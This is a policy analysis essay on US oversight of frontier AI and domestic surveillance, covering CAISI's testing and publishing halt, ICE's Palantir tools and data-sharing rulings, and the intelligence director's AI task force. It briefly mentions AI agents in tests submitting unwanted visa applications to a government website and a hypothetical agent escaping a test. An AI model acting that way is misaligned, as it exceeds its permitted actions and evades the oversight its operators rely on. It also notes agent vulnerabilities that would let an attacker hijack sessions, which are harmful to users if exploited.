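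However, CAISI has found faults in American products, which suggests it hasn't given up on criticising companies. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that the office had discovered two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Together, they could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

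Even so, it was the company that told the public. The reports that CAISI published under its own name, and that Senator Budd praised, were about DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor of the firms that cooperate with CAISI. Unflattering reports on Chinese models please both American companies and the White House, so they are weak evidence of whether CAISI would criticise either.

The publishing halt made this worse because it let the companies control which test results became public. If CAISI tested 40 models and found serious problems in ten, the developers could announce the 30 good results and keep quiet about the rest, and the public would hear of a perfect record. Politicians ordered the halt for security reasons, but it may have increased industry capture more than any lobbying did.

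Private testers are also vulnerable to pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. CAISI at least doesn't depend on the companies it tests for its budget.

Outsiders can also bypass the testing agency and influence the president directly, and an agency closer to the president is more exposed to that influence. According to the Brennan Center, David Sacks reportedly helped to hold up the AI order two months after leaving his White House job, and some developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions.

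### Civilian, small or without a statute?

CAISI's civilian status played some part in its troubles. Officials who saw advanced models as weapons wanted them tested in secret, but CAISI published its work. The White House would never have had to tell the NSA to stop publishing. But security agencies already work under the secrecy that the White House imposed on CAISI, and that is hardly a reason to prefer them. Security agencies also face political pressure, as the 2025 purge of the NSA's leadership showed.

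CAISI's small size made it easy to take over. The plan reported in October would have brought much of its leadership under the White House by moving three people, which would be impossible at an agency as large as the NSA. A larger budget would have let CAISI buy its own computing power and survive the loss of a director. But it would not have protected its reports. CISA is many times larger and is established by statute, and it still lost a third of its staff.

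The lack of a statute explains more than any other factor. No law required CAISI to publish, so Cairncross didn't have to break the law or explain the halt to Congress. The law also didn't define who ran the office, so Lutnick could invite the White House to help run it. A duty to notify Congress, like the one in the Computer Security Act of 1987, would not have stopped the White House in June 2026, but Senator Budd wouldn't have had to learn about the halt from a newspaper.

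Laws that protect officials' jobs have held up badly. Trump removed inspectors general and members of the privacy board despite such laws, and *Slaughter* may leave Congress with little power to prevent these firings. A duty to publish an unclassified summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days would instead apply to whoever held the job, including a loyalist. A loyalist could still write a misleading summary or classify too much, so cleared congressional staff would need the full version. The duty could apply to the NSA as well as CAISI, and it would have helped in June whichever agency had been in charge.

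## Homeland Security and pooled federal data

The Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, conducts the government's most visible domestic surveillance with AI. Two of its agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), account for 134 of the 238 AI uses in its 2025 inventory. ICE's total nearly doubled in a year, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

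Nothing public suggests that ICE needed early or unrestricted access to a frontier model for this work. It uses commercially available language models to sort tips from the public, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

Homeland Security overlaps with the intelligence agencies because its Office of Intelligence and Analysis is among the agencies that the DNI coordinates. In 2020 that office circulated reports on journalists covering protests in Portland, Oregon. But deportation officers and border agents, who work outside that office, use most of the department's AI.

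### How ICE finds an address

Palantir has supplied ICE's case-management system for more than a decade. In April 2025 ICE expanded the contract to add a system called ImmigrationOS. The contract notice, ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), lists three functions: choosing whom to arrest, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and managing each case from identification to removal.

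ICE awarded Palantir the $30 million job without competitive bidding. It cited an "urgent and compelling need" and claimed that only Palantir could deliver in time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out that ICE's past reliance on Palantir may be why nobody else could do the work, so the agency could use the same argument indefinitely. In June 2026, ICE gave Palantir another order, worth about $45.8 million, to combine the agency's case files and analysis tools on one platform.

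A Palantir tool called ELITE helps officers decide where to go. It collects addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources, and uses generative AI to extract details from criminal records and warrants. It scores how likely each address is to be current and puts the people on a map. An officer can open a file on one person, export a list of targets or look for areas where many targets live. According to a leaked user guide described by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), officers may need to turn off the normal safeguards for "special operations" against predefined groups.

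Homeland Security says ELITE produces cleaned-up addresses that don't serve as a "principal basis" for any significant decision. The White House budget office requires testing, an impact assessment and an appeal process only for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. In January 2026 the department listed 51 active high-impact uses and 46 others, including ELITE, that it had presumed to be high-impact and then exempted.

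An officer still decides whom to arrest, as the department says, but officers have testified that they also use ELITE to find "target rich" areas. A map that helps choose the neighbourhood probably has a significant effect on the people in it. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, and that new employees could use the tool before they had passed background checks.

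### Faces, phones and social media

Since May 2025, officers on the street have used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Eight months after they began, ICE still hadn't finished the impact assessment or created a way for people to contest a result. CBP keeps every photograph taken with the app for 15 years, even when it matches nobody and the person is an American citizen, according to an internal privacy document described in Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026).

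In October 2025 ICE asked companies about monitoring social media around the clock for leads. ICE (2025) explained in a draft work statement that its earlier efforts to find people, which did not use social media, had "limited success". The agency has also used its larger budget to buy phone-location tools, according to NDTV's *How ICE Agents Are Using AI-Powered Tools To Track Protesters, Suspects*. In 2023 Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had used purchased location data without the required privacy assessments.

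These systems also collect information about people ICE has no power to deport. During an operation in Maine in January 2026, an ICE agent photographed people observing arrests, noted their vehicles and created records on eight of them in the Palantir system. A CBP officer ran face-recognition searches on the photographs. In March, border officers stopped one of the observers, Carlyn Williams, for extra screening on her way back from Canada, and the government has acknowledged that the agent's entry led to the stop.

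Williams and three others sued. According to *האח הגדול של טראמפ*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, Homeland Security calls the suit baseless and denies keeping a database of protesters. The department says the agent recorded people he considered a safety threat and put nobody on a terrorism watch list. Officers need to know about people who have threatened them, but officers at the border acted on one agent's recorded opinion of Williams without having seen what she did.

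### The order against information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, an order that required agencies to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records, data and software. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw or change internal guidance that hindered this access. The order also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data that outside companies hold.

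The order's stated purpose was to find waste and fraud, which is a good reason to compare some records. For example, a benefits office that can't check who has died may keep paying people after their deaths. But the order doesn't mention immigration enforcement, so it is weak support for sending ICE the address of a taxpayer or patient whom nobody suspects of fraud.

The order applies only as far as the law allows, but a president can remove the policies that agencies wrote for themselves. ICE had a policy against using healthcare data for immigration enforcement until the administration rescinded it with a memo.

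### What the Privacy Act allows

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after Watergate. It stops an agency from disclosing a person's record without written consent, but with about a dozen exceptions. Three of them matter most here:

- Employees of the agency that holds a record may see it if their work requires it. Homeland Security treats itself as a single agency for this purpose, so ICE, CBP and the intelligence office can share records without an agreement between departments.
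- An agency may disclose records for a "routine use" that is compatible with its reason for collecting them, if it has published a notice describing that use.
- The head of another agency may request particular records in writing for a specific law-enforcement activity.

The Act also restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless the records fall within an authorised law-enforcement activity. The government's claim that the Maine observers were a threat therefore matters legally as well as practically.

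The Act mostly protects citizens and lawful permanent residents, so many of the people ICE wants to deport have no rights under it. It still applies to citizens whose records are in the same files.

A later law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, requires a written agreement before agencies run certain automated comparisons of their records. An agency must also notify people and let them correct mistakes before it acts against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public sign that ICE had taken any of these steps for ELITE, but they couldn't establish that the law covers the tool. The law may not apply, because Congress wrote it mainly for checks on benefits, debts and federal payrolls.

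### The tax and Medicaid rulings

Courts have allowed some of the sharing between agencies and stopped the rest. All of these rulings are preliminary:

| Data | Court | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Tax addresses, under the agreement as written | D.C. Circuit, February 2026 | Refused to block sharing |
| Tax addresses, under the procedure the IRS used | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 | Kept sharing blocked |
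| Tax addresses ICE already had | Massachusetts district court, February 2026 | Barred ICE from using them |
| Six kinds of basic Medicaid data | San Francisco district court, December 2025 | Allowed sharing |
| Other Medicaid data | San Francisco district court, December 2025 | Blocked sharing |
| Medicaid data on people with valid visas | San Francisco district court, September 2026 | Barred ICE from access |

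Tax records have stronger protection than most. Under section 6103 of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may give another agency a person's address for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The request must already include a name and address, and the IRS may send its answer only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case. In 2025 the IRS and ICE signed an agreement to share information under these rules.

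ICE sent the IRS one file asking for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). IRS computers looked for matches and returned 47,289 addresses. For about 90% of these, they matched a name and taxpayer number without comparing the addresses. ICE's address field needed only a number that looked like a postal code, and some entries said "Unknown Address". The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5% of the matched requests, or at most about 2,360, had potentially incomplete addresses.

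The two D.C. Circuit rulings are compatible because the first considered only the text of the agreement. In that ruling, the judges found that the law protects an address less strictly than other tax information, and that a proper request can obtain it. In September a panel found that the actual procedure probably broke the law, because it didn't require ICE to supply an address or limit the answers to investigators on each case. One ICE employee had received all the answers.

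The government argued that an investigation can start with a broad look at the data, and that the restrictions would hinder law enforcement. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reported that the court called the second complaint "a gripe with Congress, not the court". In October another appeals court heard the government's challenge to the Massachusetts ruling. *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* (Manganis, 2026) reported that the judges worried the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

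Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme for people on low incomes, has no rule as strict as section 6103. Twenty-two states sued to stop the health department from giving ICE their enrolment data, and Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the sharing in August 2025. After the agencies published formal notices of their plans, he let ICE have six kinds of information: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. He called this sharing "clearly authorized by law", according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026). He blocked everything else because the policies were "totally unclear" and apparently not the result of "a coherent decisionmaking process", as Bloomberg Government's *ICE, HHS Still Limited in Medicaid Info Exchange via Court Order* (2025) reported.

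Officials say the addresses help them find people who are in the country unlawfully and may be receiving benefits. Homeland Security called the December ruling "a victory for the rule of law and American taxpayers". The drawback is that some immigrants, including parents of children who are citizens, may avoid doctors.

The two sets of rulings leave an odd gap because, when agencies pool their data, a fact is only as private as its least protected copy. ICE can't use the address it got from a person's tax return, but it may be able to get the same address from Medicaid.

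### Searching pooled records with a model

Pooling federal data worried people long before AI, but separate databases were hard to combine. Ten databases make 45 possible pairs, and each pair might once have needed its own agreement, public notice and programmer. If officials put all ten in one place, a model can search them all to answer one question in plain English. It can also cheaply read tips, arrest reports and case notes, which ordinary database searches handle badly.

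Some legal limits depend on how long the paperwork takes. If an officer needed five minutes to prepare a proper request for tax data, 1.28 million requests would take one person about 107,000 hours, or more than 50 years of work. A model could fill in the forms in an afternoon, but it couldn't supply 1.28 million real investigations with an officer personally engaged in each. Section 6103's requirement to name a responsible person will therefore probably remain effective longer than its paperwork requirement.

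The Privacy Act has a similar weakness. It covers collections that an agency searches by name or another personal identifier. ELITE's files on individuals seem to fit that definition. But an official could, without naming anybody, ask a model for everyone who recently moved to a certain street and attended a protest. If an agency searched a collection only in that way, its lawyers could argue that the Act didn't apply.

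Deleting a record may also achieve less than it used to. When ICE deleted a source record in one of its older analysis systems, the system was supposed to delete any charts or links analysts had made from it, unless they belonged to an active case. Biometric Update found no public explanation of whether the new Palantir platform will do the same. Even if Williams persuades a court to order her record deleted, a link between her car and her spouse might remain.

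### Open courts and missing watchdogs

The public knows much more about ICE's systems than about the NSA's. The Maine records came out in an ordinary lawsuit, the IRS admitted its faulty disclosures in court filings, and ICE's reasons for choosing Palantir were public. By contrast, in October the administration was still withholding the surveillance court's March ruling on Section 702 search filters.

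However, no judge has to approve ICE's search rules before officers use them. The surveillance court refused to allow one use of Section 702 until the agencies rewrote their procedures, but by the time a judge stopped the IRS from sharing addresses with ICE in November 2025, it had already sent more than 47,000. An order against using the data helps, but someone has to check that ICE obeys it. Congress's homeland security and judiciary committees can demand answers, but they have no legal right equivalent to that of the intelligence committees, which must be kept informed of all intelligence activities. When House members asked the head of the IRS about the tax data in March 2026, he mostly declined to answer because of the lawsuits.

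The public records are also unreliable. The inspector general found in February 2025 that the department had left 66 AI uses, including ICE's face recognition, out of its mandatory reports. An update to the department's AI inventory was due in April 2026 but appeared in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in this update, ICE moved a licence-plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a tool from the safeguards, and deleted the entries describing those safeguards. Outsiders could at least compare the two versions and complain, but the NSA publishes no such inventory.

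Putting a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI would not have limited any of these systems, and the choice of agency could make matters worse. CISA, which helped design the government's testing framework, is part of Homeland Security. If it became the lead overseer, one cabinet secretary would control both the test copies of new models and the officers with the most obvious domestic use for them. CAISI is a safer choice in this respect because the Commerce Department does not carry out deportations, although officials could cite the silos order to argue for sharing CAISI's unclassified software too.

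## The intelligence director as head of the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), in charge of a White House task force on AI, and Clayton kept his intelligence job. The NSA's power to designate models concerns hacking, but the task force covers almost all AI policy. The new role put an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

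### An announcement and an unpublished charter

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a Truth Social post, which Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces. He asked the force to keep America ahead in AI and to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. He named four leaders, who would report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

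The post set no deadline for the report. The 120-day limit comes from Clayton and from a charter that the Wall Street Journal described but the White House did not release with the announcement. If the 120 days run from the date of the post, the report is due on 1 February 2027. It should cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

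Press accounts differ on who runs the force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, wrote that Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, would head it together. Trump's post lists four leaders without ranking them. The reported charter makes Clayton the chair, and Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* gives a longer list of members:

| Role | People |
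|---|---|
| Chair | Clayton |
| Vice chairs | Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office |
| Members | Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Wiles, her deputy Richard Walters and others |
| Outside participants | David Sacks, the previous AI czar; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state |

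Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic a threat, and Hegseth signed the designation. Both men were advising the president on how to treat AI companies while the government was fighting Anthropic in court.

The force has no regulatory power, and neither the post nor the reported charter gives it a budget. The charter calls for ways to improve the government's response to hacks and other incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. But several of the force's members run agencies that do have power. The FTC can sue a company, and the Pentagon can exclude a supplier. The Justice Department, which can prosecute companies, has started its own Super Intelligence Task Force. If Clayton persuaded these agencies to act together, he could put a lot of pressure on a developer without any new law.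 Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that the force was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

The charter also allows officials to extend the force's work or transfer it to an agency. In May the White House had considered putting a new AI evaluation centre in the DNI's office. If Clayton recommends a permanent overseer, his office will be an obvious candidate, so he has an interest in what he recommends. He hasn't said publicly that he wants the role for his office.

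### A markets regulator's approach

Clayton, who became DNI only in August 2026, is not a career intelligence officer. He had been a corporate lawyer and the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan, and from 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. His official biography, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, credits the SEC under him with more than 2,300 enforcement actions and over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits. He has cited the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples of how AI governance might develop.

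The accord that Trump signed with AI executives on 29 September resembles the way public companies control their accounts. The signatories were the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, for example for hacking and biological or chemical threats.
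2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses it.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees both sets of checkers.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have similar layers of financial control, but Congress backed those with criminal penalties and created a board to inspect the auditors. The AI accord is voluntary. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A developer could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test and still keep its promise.

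On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and set some dates, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

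The companies said only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting on time. The new auditors will have about a month to work before the force's report is due, so Clayton's recommendations will probably depend more on the companies' promises than on the auditors' findings.

The accord also creates a legal risk for its signatories, which plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Ferguson's commission enforces antitrust law, so the administration is encouraging meetings that one of the force's leaders could investigate. A company might therefore hesitate to criticise the force, and would have the same worry if Ferguson led it instead of Clayton.

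### Who would receive the incident reports

In an interview on 17 October, Clayton told Lara Trump that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He was considering whether to require AI companies to report incidents, and gave the example of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department's website during tests. He said a company is responsible if its product breaks into a website.

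This is a tougher position than the administration took at the start of October, when officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave most risk management to the industry. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quoted Bessent saying that people at the companies "have to accept responsibility". Mandatory reporting is sensible because a company has reasons to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure, and other companies may be about to make the same mistake. But a general duty to report would probably need an act of Congress, and the force's charter refers only to existing powers.

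The surveillance risk depends on what the companies have to report and to whom. A report that an AI agent escaped from a test needn't mention any customer, but a report that someone used a model to plan a crime could include that person's entire conversation. If a company handled a billion conversations a day and had to report one in every 100,000 as possible misuse, the government would receive 10,000 conversations a day, or about 3.65 million a year. Many would come from novelists, students and security researchers who had done nothing wrong.

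If those reports went to the DNI's office, intelligence analysts could compare them with everything else they hold. Sending them to a civilian agency would be safer only if the law limited what that agency could pass on. Congress could require companies to remove users' names and messages unless a judge had approved their disclosure, and it could allow the reports to be used only for fixing AI systems. The risk is still hypothetical, because as of early December no such collection had begun and Clayton had not publicly proposed a detailed rule.

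### A second White House job

Clayton has already become acting national cyber director as well, a post he would hold until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026), published on 23 November. In that post he runs the White House office that helped ask OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Under the plan reported in October, the office would also share control of some senior staff at CAISI.

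The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director about covered frontier models. This requirement used to give a White House official outside the intelligence agencies a chance to object. Now the NSA's director consults Clayton, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The NSA must still consult CISA's director and the president's science adviser.

Clayton is also supposed to help the intelligence agencies use more AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the June memorandum that gave the agencies this task. The White House addressed it to 15 officials, and Clayton now holds two of their jobs. He advises the president on how to control AI companies while overseeing agencies that want those companies' best products. The NSA has a similar dual role, but Clayton's covers much more of the government.

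Companies have another reason to stay on good terms with Clayton. As DNI, he and the attorney general can jointly order a communications company to hand over messages under Section 702, a power that a commerce secretary leading the force would not have. A company that wanted to influence the task force's report might be less willing to challenge one of those orders in the surveillance court. This could happen without any threat from Clayton, and it would be very hard to prove.

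### What the law allows the DNI to do at home

The law doesn't clearly forbid the arrangement. In the *National Security Act of 1947*, as later amended, Congress gave the DNI no role in leading domestic AI policy but didn't rule out every assignment outside intelligence. The DNI may not also run the CIA or another intelligence agency. The Act bars the CIA from police work and internal security. That ban doesn't name the DNI, but the Act gives him no police powers. Under the section of the U.S. Code on his responsibilities, he can't direct wiretaps or searches under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act unless a statute or executive order authorises it.

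When Congress created the post of DNI in 2004, it also specified that the director "shall not be located within the Executive Office of the President". The commission on the September 11 attacks had recommended putting the director there, but critics feared that this would make him too political. Clayton now temporarily leads an office that the law places inside the Executive Office. A court might well decide that the restriction covers only the location of the DNI's own office, not whether he can hold a second job, but the arrangement still weakens the separation that Congress wanted.

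Since 2004 the legal definition of national intelligence has included information gathered inside the United States about threats to the country. Executive Order 12333 requires intelligence employees to follow the attorney general's rules on Americans' information and, generally, to reveal who they work for before joining an American organisation on an agency's behalf.

These rules govern intelligence work by the agencies, so they cover only part of what the task force does. Suppose its staff met leaders of a church that opposed the use of AI in policing. An intelligence officer who added their names to an agency database would have to follow the rules, but a White House aide who kept a list of the same names might not. The Privacy Act, which limits such records, and freedom-of-information law generally don't cover the president's closest advisers.

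A task force that consulted only AI companies would be worse than one that also meets with religious and consumer groups, and meeting with a church isn't spying. No public evidence suggests that anyone has used the task force's outreach to collect information on these groups. It is more likely that some groups will speak less freely, or not come, because the chairman runs the intelligence agencies. The DNI's office has a civil liberties protection officer, but that officer reports to Clayton and has no clear authority over a White House body.

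The public may also struggle to find out what happens at the meetings. The Federal Advisory Committee Act usually requires government committees with outside members to hold open meetings and release their papers. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, an appeals court ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. Sacks and Rice are "external participants", so the act may not apply to the force. The DNI can also exempt committees that his office sets up or uses, if he decides that national security requires it. It is unclear whether he could do this for a White House task force, but a commerce secretary would not have that option.

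### How people reacted

Many early critics worried more about weak rules than about spying. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsors a bill for civilian oversight of AI, told CNN that the administration lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, asked whether the force would produce real protections or be a public-relations exercise. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press after the accord that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

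Civil-liberties groups had already objected to the administration's habit of treating AI safety as a secret national-security matter. Clayton's statements give them some reason for concern. He called AI a "national security issue" in September and rejected a pause in its development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Even if he is right about the danger from foreign hackers, he could be the wrong person to decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

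Clayton has also received mostly positive marks in Washington, according to Gold, and one person called him "hyper-competent". His years at the SEC probably make him more willing to demand disclosure from companies than a career spy would be, and Ferguson brings experience of consumer protection. Neither man is independent of the president, though. And if the task force's powers become permanent, Clayton's background as a prosecutor won't restrain the next DNI.

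### Congress after January

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the new members take office on 3 January 2027. Democratic committee chairs will then be able to demand documents and call witnesses that Republican chairs chose not to pursue. The force's report is due about four weeks after they take over. Trump doesn't have to publish it, but a committee can ask for it.

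Congress may find Clayton easier to question than his predecessor as AI czar. Presidents of both parties have claimed that close White House advisers don't have to testify, but a DNI needs Senate confirmation and appears regularly before the intelligence committees, which also influence his office's budget. The Senate confirmed Clayton by only 51 votes to 47, as Scripps News' *Jay Clayton set to be tapped as administration's new AI czar* reported, so he can expect difficult questions from its new majority. He could still insist on answering some of them in closed session, which the consumer protection and commerce committees might not attend, even though they know the most about much of the force's work.

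A Democratic Congress might not try to push the intelligence agencies out of AI policy. Jim Himes, the likely chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wants both the NSA and the Commerce Department involved. If Congress does try, Trump can veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. If officials ignore a subpoena, Congress can refer them for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case.

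If Senate Democrats delayed Davies's confirmation as national cyber director to put pressure on Trump, they would leave the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of the White House cyber office for longer. Federal law generally limits acting officials to 210 days, but they can stay longer while a nomination is pending. Davies's nomination will lapse if the current Senate adjourns for good without acting on it, and Trump would then have to submit it again.
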